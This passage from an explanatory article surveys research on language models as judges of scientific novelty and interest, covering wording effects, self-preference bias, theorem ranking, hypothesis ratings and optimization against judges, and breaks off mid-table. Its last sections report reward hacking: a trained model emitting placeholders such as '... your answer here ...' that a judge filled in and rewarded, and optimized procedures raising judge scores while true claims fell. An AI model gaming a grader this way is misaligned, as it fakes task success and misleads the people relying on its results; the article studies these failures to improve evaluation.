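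Another weakness of the labels is that reviewers rated "novelty and significance" together, so a low score could mean that an idea was new but unimportant. The lowest category also has only 15 ideas, so the benchmark can only roughly measure how judges treat unoriginal work.

A judge's leniency also depends on how the question is asked. In tests by Sternlicht and colleagues, GPT-5.4 tended to reject too many ideas when it had to give a yes-or-no verdict under a prompt with strict warnings. Anyone using a judge to filter an archive should therefore check how many candidates it accepts under the exact prompt they plan to use.

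### When a text claims to be new

A judge that reads only a description of an idea may accept the author's claim that the idea is new. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) looked for signs of this in 99,245 articles from the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. Several versions of ChatGPT had scored the articles from 1 to 4 based on their titles and abstracts.

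The researchers compiled 282 three-word phrases that signal a claim of novelty, such as "the first evidence" and "a novel mechanism". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one. On average, these abstracts scored 0.080 to 0.106 points higher than the others in all four broad subject groups. The difference was mainly in originality. In health and life sciences, for example, abstracts with a phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality, but only 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 for rigour.

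This pattern doesn't show that the phrases raised the scores. Researchers who have done something new have good reason to say so, and a judge that assessed novelty perfectly would also give their articles higher scores. Abstract length could also contribute, since longer abstracts have more room for such phrases and may score higher for other reasons.

Expert scores for each article would help separate these explanations, but the assessment's organizers had deleted those scores, so Kousha and Thelwall used the average score of each article's department. In 33 of 34 subject areas, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases higher, relative to their department's average, than articles without them. This could happen without any bias, because the articles with novelty phrases may be more original than others from the same department, and a departmental average doesn't capture that difference.

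Researchers can answer the question by changing a paper's wording but not its research. Kousha and Thelwall describe an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who used language models to rewrite 120 ICLR submissions with more assertive or more cautious claims of novelty. Five model reviewers generally gave the assertive versions higher scores and the cautious versions lower ones, although the effect varied between models. So wording can affect a judge's score, at least for machine-learning papers. It is still unknown how much of the difference across the 99,245 articles comes from wording.

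### Self-preference

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst of the six judges on the pairs that included its own ideas. This could be self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the output's quality justifies. But Sonnet also did worst on the human pairs, where none of the ideas were its own, so it may simply be a weaker judge.

A model can also seem biased when it isn't, for example if it picks its own answers 80% of the time and 80% of them really are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used questions whose answers a program could check, and looked at cases where the judge preferred its own wrong answer.

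Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this doesn't isolate self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may not know the right answer, and so might choose a wrong one whoever wrote it. They added a control:

1. The judge compares its own wrong answer with another model's right answer.
2. It then compares a different model's wrong answer with the same right answer.
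3. The researchers subtract the probability of choosing the wrong answer in the second comparison from the probability in the first.

On a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4% and other models' wrong answers about 42.1%, a self-preference of 23.3 points. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.5%, with a self-preference of only 0.3 points.

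Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. About half of the individual results were still statistically significant, so the bias is real for some models and tasks. But earlier studies greatly overstated its size. Most of the judges were older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used a different method that doesn't need right answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored responses from 20 models, and the researchers paired responses whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each model chose its own response from a pair, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include its responses.

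More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. Having the judge compare responses on several separate qualities, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The definition of equal quality is the weak point, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same response, and a gap of 0.25 is smaller than that. Even so, three people's judgments of which responses were equal matched the automatic method 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

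Neither study tested judgments of novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, come closer. They took published computer science papers and used language models to reconstruct the research question behind each one. Other models then read the earlier work that the paper had built on and proposed five questions of their own. For 50 papers, two experts and two judges compared the best of GPT-5.5's five questions with the published paper's question, and decided which was less obvious:

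| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Second expert | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The details of this result don't fit simple self-preference. In the full benchmark, both judges rated GPT-5.5's questions above their own. Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's best question to the paper's 79.3% of the time, and its own best question to the paper's 69.7% of the time. Gemini had also written the final wording of the papers' questions, so a preference for its own prose would have favoured those.

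The comparison also set five of the model's questions against one other question. If all six were equally good and a judge ranked them at random, one of the model's five would come first 5/6 of the time, or 83%. That is close to Gemini's 82%, although these judges scored from 0 to 3, which would produce many ties.

As another explanation, the experts said they found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow and too closely tied to the earlier papers. When prompted to rate this directly, the judges picked the paper's question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the 50 pairs. They could detect the weakness but didn't treat it as a lack of novelty. Some of the apparent self-preference may therefore be a different standard of novelty that several models share.

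### A test to run before trusting a judge

These results suggest a fairly cheap test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether generator A produces more novel ideas than generator B. They collect 100 pairs with one idea from each, put A's idea first in half of them, and run the judge once. It prefers A's idea in 58 pairs. The researcher then repeats the run with one change at a time. All the counts here are invented:

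| Change | Verdicts that differ from the first run | Pairs that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeat the call) | 6 | 56 |
| Swap the order | 18 | 60 |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 27 | 45 |
| Use a different judge | 31 | 49 |

The first row measures random variation. Swapping the order changes 12 more verdicts than repetition does, so the judge is probably sensitive to position. The effect on the total is small because A's idea came first in only half the pairs. If it had always come first, the same bias could have produced a false lead for A.

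The paraphrase matters most for this comparison. It switches the verdict from A to B on 20 pairs and from B to A on 7, which turns A's lead into a deficit. The researcher can't conclude that A is better, even though the judge gave the same verdict 94% of the time when nothing changed. A single paraphrase could also be unusually bad, so it makes sense to try several.

If the judge will filter an archive, the researcher should also test it on known duplicates. Suppose the researcher rewords 40 entries already in the archive and adds 20 ideas that people agree are new, and the judge accepts 10 of the duplicates and 16 of the new ideas. Most of a search's candidates may be repeats, so a 25% error rate on duplicates can let in more copies than new ideas. With 900 repeats and 100 new ideas, the filter would accept about 225 repeats and 80 new ideas, so roughly three quarters of the archive's additions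 would be copies.

Sternlicht and colleagues mention a related test by Liu and Zhai (2026), who insert a paper into the collection of earlier work and check whether its novelty score changes as it should. The test is useful for judges that search a collection, because they can fail in the search as well as in the verdict.

Swapping the order of the ideas, paraphrasing them, repeating the judgment and changing the judge reveal only disagreement, so these tests can't detect a mistake that every judge makes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes this point about reversing the order and averaging several judges. In one of its comparisons, the judges' ratings of how wordy a response was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Adding more judges with the same habit would only make the result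 look more reliable. Known duplicates can reveal a shared failure to recognize copies, but finding other shared errors requires human judgments of the kind of ideas the judge will assess.

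## Model judgments compared with what experts single out

Peer reviews contain explicit verdicts on novelty, but researchers rarely write down how interesting they find a result. They show it indirectly, by choosing what to teach, name or put in an introduction. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) used such choices to test whether a language-model judge can predict which theorems mathematicians single out. Mathematics suits this test because a formal library records each theorem's statement, its proof and the earlier results the proof uses.

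### Marked, listed and named theorems

The main data came from Mathlib, a library written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. Gangloff took 237,115 theorems written by people and gave each one three yes-or-no labels:

- **Marked:** the documentation of the theorem's file includes it among the main results. This label applies to 3,205 theorems.
- **Listed:** the theorem is on one of four lists kept alongside the library, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
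- **Named:** a comment in the code calls the theorem by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". This applies to 1,684 theorems.

The labels overlap very little, so they give three fairly separate views of what mathematicians pick out.

Gangloff then computed 15 features of each theorem, all available as soon as someone has proved it and before anyone has used it. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of assumptions and how unexpected its wording is to a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results beneath it, and how widely those results are spread over areas of mathematics. The measure of spread is entropy:

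H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₘ log₂ pₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the results from each of m areas. A proof that uses only algebra scores 0, and one that draws equally on four areas scores 2. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, estimated each feature's weight from the labels.

The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. It received a theorem's statement without the theorem's name and rated how significant working mathematicians would consider the theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark.

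To compare the two, Gangloff used AUROC, the probability that a ranking puts a randomly chosen theorem with the label above a randomly chosen one without it. Suppose two marked theorems score 0.9 and 0.4, and three unmarked ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The first marked theorem beats all three unmarked ones and the second beats two, so the ranking gets five of six pairs right and its AUROC is 0.83. A random ranking would average 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Gangloff compared theorems only within the same area of mathematics, then averaged over the areas:

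| How theorems were ranked | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features and judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature did as well as the whole set, so systems that use one formula to measure interest may judge it poorly. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, so a rule that rewards long proofs would undervalue it.

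Adding how often later theorems used a result changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. So most of what can be learned from these features about mathematicians' choices of theorems is available as soon as a theorem is proved.

The features had an advantage over the judge because the regression learned from thousands of labelled theorems, while the judge was not trained on the labels. The better scores from combining the two are more informative because they show that the judge's ratings add information missing from the features.

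### What the judge knows about the canon

The judge was also at a disadvantage because it saw only the statement, while several of the best features describe the proof. Gangloff therefore repeated the comparison on about 24,000 theorems and gave the judge the proofs as well:

| How theorems were ranked | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.812 |
| Judge, statement and proof | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.794 |
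| All features and judge | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.835 |

The judge now led clearly on listed theorems, while the differences on the other two labels were within the margin of error. A larger judge, Llama 3.1 70B, showed a similar pattern when given only the statements.

The judge's lead over the features was about the same on every list, including the undergraduate curriculum, and it did slightly worse than the features on named theorems. If it led because it recognized famous statements from its training, its lead should have been largest on the lists of landmark theorems, and it should have led on named theorems too. Gangloff concludes that the judge knows the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. A theorem's place in the canon is a fact about the community, so the features can't capture it.

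This explanation is plausible, but Gangloff reached it by elimination and didn't test it directly. It fits another experiment, which tried to predict later additions to the lists from their contents at four past dates. The judge beat the features for all four dates, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.831 for the earliest. But the additions it ranked highest included Roth's theorem and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which were classics long before anyone put them on these lists. The judge's training data may also have included the list files.

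Knowledge of the canon is much less useful in an open-ended search, because a new theorem isn't yet in any canon. But the judge had some skill with unfamiliar results. Gangloff collected 1,418 papers posted after the models were released and asked which of their theorems the authors had stated in the introduction. The judge's AUROC was 0.702, slightly higher than its 0.674 on older papers, so it wasn't relying on memory of the papers. The features reached only 0.590, probably because ordinary papers leave much of a proof's dependence on earlier work implicit.

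Both judges were open models from 2024, far behind the leading models of late 2026. A current model might rank theorems better, but it would also have learned more of the canon in training, so a higher score on the lists wouldn't by itself show better judgment of new work.

### How much of the preference is shared

Mathematicians might value different things for different purposes. To test this, Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights to all three labels, along with a separate adjustment for each. The share of the predictive signal that the common weights retain is:

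share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the label's own weights − 0.5)

For marked theorems this is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named theorems. The shared weights give higher scores to theorems with a long proof of a short statement, a deep chain of earlier results and a proof that draws on several areas.

These percentages are inflated because the shared weights were trained on all three labels, including the one being predicted. Gangloff also ran a stricter test, training on one label and testing on another. Weights trained on named theorems reached 0.706 on marked ones, which retains about 73% of the signal by the same formula. Across the six combinations, the share retained ranges from roughly 73% to 95%. By this measure, mathematicians' preferences are still largely shared, but less uniformly than in the test with shared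 weights.

Giving each area of mathematics its own weights didn't improve the predictions, but individual authors had small, stable preferences. When Gangloff split each author's papers in half, the weights from the two halves resembled each other four to six times more closely than weights from two random sets of papers in the same field.

Some of the preference also carried over to other libraries. The Mathlib weights predicted a list of 100 famous theorems in Metamath, a library with a different logic and community, almost as well as weights learned on Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). But they failed on theorems with names such as "commutative law", ranking them below the rest. These theorems are elementary rules with short proofs, which people name because they use them constantly.

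Being singled out is only a proxy for being interesting. A theorem may be on a curriculum because it's easy to prove in class, or have a name because its author was famous. An interesting theorem may go unnoticed because few people read the paper it's in. Gangloff argues that such distortions affect the labels differently, so a pattern common to all three labels is unlikely to come from any one distortion. This argument doesn't help with results that every group has overlooked.

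### 6,749 scientists rate generated hypotheses

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each scientist received five hypotheses and rated each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as their own willingness to pursue it.

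The hypotheses came from 26 models. For each paper, the 19 models that answer without a reasoning stage produced hypotheses that clustered around similar ideas. The seven reasoning models produced hypotheses about as varied as the human authors' own, which fits the finding that reasoning increased variety in some of the mutation chains described earlier.

However, all the models were narrow in another way, almost never proposing that an expected effect was absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, but for 90.6% of those papers, no model did. A diversity score based on embeddings could easily miss this gap, because "the drug affects sleep" and "the drug has no effect on sleep" are nearly the same text.

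Bao and colleagues then had three models rate the hypotheses under the same instructions as the scientists. The highest correlation with the scientists' ratings on any measure was 0.35, which explains about 12% of the variation in those ratings. The models scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely changed this. Such a judge would filter an archive poorly, because a threshold low enough to admit the good ideas would also admit most of the bad ones.

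The judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9 and the authors' 4.36. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so the survey can't show how large this difference should have been.

### Training a judge on human ratings

The survey also provided material for training a judge. Bao and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs in which one scientist had rated one hypothesis higher than another, and trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to give each hypothesis a score s. The standard formula for learning from such pairs is:

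probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores so that the hypotheses scientists preferred get high probabilities, with an extra term for how far apart the two ratings were. These are the percentages of pairs that each judge ordered correctly in a separate test:

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
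|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64 | 62 | 67 |
| Best ready-made model of human preferences | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, no training on the ratings | 43 | 41 | 55 |

Training clearly helped, but the last row makes the gain look larger than it was, because the judge in that row scored the hypotheses separately and often gave both nearly the same rating. Judges that compared the two hypotheses directly were right 53% to 61% of the time, although their choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question. Sternlicht and colleagues also found that rephrasing changed judgments of novelty.

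Bao and colleagues point out that the trained judges did better than human reviewers, who agreed on only 61% of pairs of conference submissions. The comparison is loose because the reviewers assessed full papers, while the trained judges only had to order two short hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. Different reviewers could have scored the two papers in a pair, so differences in strictness lowered the reviewers' agreement.

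SciMuse, a system that suggests collaborations between scientists, provides a second test of training. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rate 4,451 ideas from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). GPT-4 wrote each idea for the person who would rate it, using the titles of recent papers by that person and a possible collaborator. For most ideas, GPT-4 also received a pair of concepts drawn from a map of 58 million papers.

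The average rating was 2.40 and the most common was 1, but 24.9% of the ideas got a 4 or 5. The low average may be due as much to the task as to GPT-4. In a small follow-up with six group leaders in physics-related fields, ideas that doctoral students wrote in ten minutes averaged 2.47, compared with 2.50 for ideas from GPT-4 and 2.58 for those from the much newer GPT-5.2.

Gu and Krenn tried two ways of predicting which ideas would get a rating of 4 or 5. One was a small neural network trained on the ratings. Its inputs were features of each idea's two concepts, such as how many other concepts they were linked to, and did not include the text of the idea. The other was a language model that had not been trained on the ratings. It ranked the ideas by comparing them two at a time, tens of thousands of times.

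| Method | AUROC | Share of the top five that people rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ratings | 0.632 | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.674 | 45.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.604 | 41.0% |

GPT-4o ranked the ideas better overall, while the trained network was slightly better at the top of the list, where a user would look. Both roughly doubled the share of interesting ideas compared with choosing at random. Training on human ratings therefore isn't enough to beat a general judge if the trained model has much less information.

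Each idea had only one rater, so the study can't distinguish what interests scientists in general from what interested one person. It does suggest that interest differs from expected impact. Ideas built on concepts that a program predicted would attract citations scored slightly lower than those built on random concepts (2.35 against 2.45), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

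### When experts disagree

A judge can match experts only as far as the experts agree with each other. This was a problem in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Initially, the researchers agreed with each other on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

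The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement with people outside the discussion was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

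The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Most of the other models were close to chance, and with so few pairs, each result is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. The models near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time, so doing well on such tests didn't reliably make a model a good judge of proposals.

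Models erred partly because they favoured the proposal that better answered the question that had prompted it, although the scoring guide said not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

The 77% figure applies only to pairs chosen because someone found them clear. For ordinary proposals, the initial 53% suggests there was little shared preference for a model to learn. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports that objection, since it allowed about six minutes to score each proposal and four to discuss it.

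Other studies found closer agreement between models and experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The scores of the three best judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

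The *IdeaScientist* comparison favours the judges, because averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual noise. If a judge has the same correlation r with each of two experts, whose correlation with each other is c, its correlation with their average is:

r × √(2 / (1 + c))

With c = 0.56, the square root is about 1.13, so a judge that scores 0.51 to 0.59 against the average would score about 0.45 to 0.52 against a single expert. This is somewhat below the 0.56 between the experts.

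The experts in these two studies also agreed with each other much more than those in *TASTE* did at first. This may be because the ideas came from six and nine systems, so some were plainly better than others, whereas one model wrote all the *TASTE* proposals. A search usually chooses among candidates from a single generator, which is closer to *TASTE*. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more human data, with over 6,000 votes from 105 researchers who compared two proposals at a time. The accuracy of its 14 judges on overall quality ranged from 59.5% to 72.6%, with most in the low to middle 60s.

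### Established taste and value nobody yet sees

All these tests score a judge on how well it agrees with what experts already think. An open-ended search also needs a judge that can recognize stepping stones, whose value may not be apparent to anyone when they first appear. Three experiments in Gangloff's study come closer to testing this ability.

The first comparison used close variants of theorems, which a search produces in large numbers. A language model wrote specialized, weakened, generalized and trivial versions of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. With the trivial versions removed, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for random choice. So it often preferred a variant to the original.

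The second tested whether the judge could predict which numbered results in a paper later authors would cite. The judge's AUROC was 0.591, compared with 0.625 for a simple rule based on whether the result was in the introduction and whether its authors had called it a theorem or a lemma. The authors' own view of what mattered therefore predicted later citations better than the judge did.

The third experiment concerned definitions. A good definition is a clear case of a stepping stone, because mathematicians value definitions for the theorems they make possible. Gangloff tested whether the judge could predict which definitions Mathlib's contributors had marked as main ones. The judge's AUROC was 0.549, close to chance. The features available at the start reached only 0.609, while counts of later use reached 0.677. Among 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024, the early features added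 almost nothing to predictions of which ones people would use more later.

Training on expert ratings may not help here and could make matters worse. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on its probability of being true as on its novelty. The scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, though they rated these as less novel. A judge trained to predict willingness would learn the same caution. Bao and colleagues trained their judge on the other three ratings, but they warn that it still captures current taste and will need updating as fields change.

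The opposite view is that ideas outside current taste are mostly bad. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write over 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared them with 2026 papers in the same fields. Experts who didn't know where the proposals came from rated them lowest when their ideas matched no human paper. According to the paper, these low ratings suggest "weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities".

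Most of the unusual ideas that the experts rated low probably are poor, since most unusual ideas are. But the experts shared a research culture with the people who wrote the 2026 papers, so they would probably also have given a low rating to an opportunity the whole field had overlooked. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, avoid this problem by treating a model's departure from the direction researchers chose as a preference to describe. They found that models tended to choose scaling up or generalizing existing results. This shows which directions a model would favor in a search, but not whether the search would find more by following them.

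Mathlib's history would allow a more direct test of whether a judge can recognize valuable definitions before the community does. Researchers could take definitions that had hardly any uses at some past date and have them ranked by a judge whose training data ended before that date. They could then check whether the definitions that later became widely used ranked above the others.

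## Optimizing for a judge when the truth can be looked up

Agreement with experts is an indirect test of a judge, since the experts may be wrong. A more direct test needs a subject in which every claim is known to be true or false. Yang and Shi (2026) built such a subject in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, so they could optimize a system for a judge's ratings and then look up how many of its claims were true.

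### Claims with known answers

The claims are about two public tables of machine-learning results. NAS-Bench-201 gives the accuracy of 15,625 versions of a small image-recognition network on three sets of images. Each version has six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations, including one that removes the connection. HPOBench covers 30,000 settings of a simpler network on three tasks.

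Each claim is that a change helps more, or helps less, under some condition. One such claim is that changing connection 2 to a 3×3 convolution helps less when connection 0 is missing. The change applies to 12,500 networks, and connection 0 is missing in 2,500 of them. The program averages the effect of the change over those 2,500 and subtracts the average over the other 10,000.

The differences are −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57 percentage points on the three image sets. Yang and Shi count a claim about this table as true only if the difference is at least 2 points in the stated direction on all three. This claim is false because the first difference is 0.07 points too small. By their rules, 198 of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201 are true, and 41 of the 296 about HPOBench.

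These claims are much narrower than research ideas, and the models may have learned parts of both tables in training. But whether the claims are true doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Excess truth

A system could get nearly everything right by proposing only obvious claims. Yang and Shi therefore measure excess truth, or how many more of a system's claims are true than a panel of other language models expected:

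R = sum of (T − p) over all the claims

T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and p is the panel's probability that the claim is true. The panel members rated every possible claim without access to the tables. Yang and Shi then calibrated the ratings against the known answers, so about 30% of the claims with a p of 0.3 should be true. The panel that scores a model's claims never includes that model.

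Here is R for four invented claims:

| Claim | p | T | T − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Total | 1.9 | 2 | +0.1 |

The panel expected 1.9 true claims and there were 2, so R is 0.1. Most of the credit comes from B, which the panel doubted. (AutoDiscovery's Bayesian surprise instead measures how far a result moves one model's belief.)

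R can also rise when a smaller share of claims is true. Suppose another system makes four claims with a p of 0.1 each, and one is true. Its R is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, although only 25% of its claims are true, compared with 50% in the table. Yang and Shi therefore also report precision, the share of claims that are true. They count a rise in R as an improvement only if precision is at least 0.8 times that of the comparison system.

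An earlier version of their surprise measure failed differently. They asked the panel only for the probability that a change helps more under the condition, and treated the remainder as the probability that it helps less. But the remainder also included the probability of no consistent difference, which the Claude models on the panel usually considered the most likely outcome. As a result, no true "helps less" claim could count as surprising, although more than half of the true claims were of this kind.

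Under that measure, three rounds of pre-registered tests seemed to show that Claude models found more surprising truths after reading experimental results. The results had mostly moved the models toward "helps more" claims. When Yang and Shi asked the same panel about all three outcomes, the benefit disappeared, so a faulty measure of surprise can mislead a study even when it has exact answers about truth.

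### What happened when a judge set the target

Claude Opus 5.5 was both the optimizer and the judge. In each of three rounds, it proposed three procedures for generating claims, each with its own instructions, roles and selection rule. The program ran each procedure six times, and the judge rated the resulting sets of claims for novelty and quality. The best new procedure replaced the current one if it scored higher.

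The researchers developed the procedure with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on NAS-Bench-201, then used it unchanged on HPOBench and with two other generators. They compared it with a plain request for ten claims, using 24 runs of each. The judge's scale runs from 2 to 20, and the rises come from a repeat judging that covered all six cases:

| Table | Generator | Rise in judge's rating | Precision, plain request | Precision, optimized for judge |
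|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | .79 | .43 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.62 | .87 | .28 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.67 | .69 | .26 |
| HPOBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.42 | .82 | .43 |
| HPOBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.92 | .90 | .42 |
| HPOBench | GPT-6 Astra | 0.46 | .89 | .35 |

Ratings rose in every case, while the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%.

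The optimized instructions explain much of the fall. They banned claims that depend on the current setting of the part being changed, and claims whose condition leaves that part unused, "because experts find them obvious". On NAS-Bench-201, 27.5% of all possible claims of the first kind are true. The share is 17.3% for claims whose condition removes another connection, which include most of the second kind, and only 6.7% for the rest. The ban therefore steered the generators toward claims that are usually false.

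On HPOBench, the claims were also true less often than similar claims that came from plain requests (35–43% compared with 80–96%).

Persuasive explanations don't account for all of the increase in ratings, because the judge still rated the optimized claims significantly higher in four of the six cases when it saw the claims alone. GPT-6 Astra, as a second judge, rated the optimized claims higher for novelty but lower for quality in all six cases, so its total score hardly changed. A second judge could have raised some doubt about the procedure, but only the tables showed how much less accurate the claims had become.

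R alone would not have shown the damage in two cases. On NAS-Bench-201, R rose by 0.88 for Sonnet and 1.04 for GPT while precision collapsed. The panel had also doubted many of the new false claims, so those claims lowered R only slightly.

These results come from one procedure and one optimizer run, so they show that optimizing for a judge can do this much harm, but not how often it does. In a smaller test on a private table, which the models could not have memorized, precision similarly fell from .40 to .03 as the judge's rating rose from 6.63 to 8.75.

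*HindSight* (2026) found a related problem with actual research ideas. It scores generated ideas by whether matching papers later appeared, and ideas that judges rated as more novel tended to score lower. That score has its own bias, because it counts an original idea as a failure if nobody pursued it within 30 months.

### Drafting 30 claims and keeping 10

The optimizer also produced a more useful procedure when its target was the number of true claims that the panel doubted. It used the early, faulty measure of doubt, but the gain remained under R. In this procedure, Sonnet drafts 30 claims, and a separate call keeps ten, with instructions to choose claims that the model rates at least 55% likely but predicts other models will rate below 50%.

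On NAS-Bench-201 this raised R by 1.77 per run over a plain request, and precision went from .79 to .83. The selection mattered more than the larger draft:

| How the ten claims were chosen | R per run |
|---|---|
| Plain request for ten | 1.10 |
| Ten at random from the 30 | 1.32 |
| The ten the model considered most likely, from similar drafts | 0.91 |
| The ten that best fit the rule | 2.87 |

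It isn't clear why the rule works. When Yang and Shi separately asked Sonnet how likely each claim was to be true, it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept and 45% of those it had dropped.

The gain also depends on a few recurring claims. The 240 kept claims include only 93 different ones, and without the ten that contributed most, the lead over the plain request falls to 0.07. The largest contribution came from avoiding the false claim about connection 2, which plain requests often produced. The panel gave that claim a probability of 0.97, so a miss of 0.07 points had a large effect.

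Removing the most helpful claims is a harsh test, so the researchers also resampled the claims along with the runs. This widened the 90% interval for the gain from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. The gain stayed above zero with panels of other models, but with Sonnet's own beliefs as the panel, it was 1.25 and was no longer distinguishable from zero under the resampling.

Yang and Shi chose this procedure after looking at 19 evaluations. They then confirmed it in new runs, but only for Sonnet on one table. When they applied the selection rule to claims from GPT, it helped on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench.

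### A judge that supplied the missing idea

Training a model on a judge's verdicts puts much more pressure on the judge than changing the model's instructions does. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to propose ideas in answer to research questions taken from published papers. The judge compared each idea with the paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the core method matched and 0 otherwise.

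A judge can reward an empty answer even when the correct one is in its prompt. In one training run, the average reward stayed near 0 for six passes through the data, then rose sharply and was close to 1 by the eleventh. But the model had stopped proposing ideas and was writing placeholders such as "... your answer here ...". The judge, which had the question and the abstract in its prompt, filled in the missing idea while reasoning. It then found that this idea matched the abstract and rewarded the model.

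This is a purer case of judge exploitation than QDAIF's story advertisements, because the output had no content. The researchers found it by reading outputs that earned the full reward, and fixed it by changing the judge.

They tried more than 50 judge prompts and tested the designs on 177 examples that seven experts had labelled. In the final design, two copies of a model break the idea and the abstract into their methods and debate whether they match, and a third copy decides.

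| Judge | Accepted ideas that were real matches | Real matches that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
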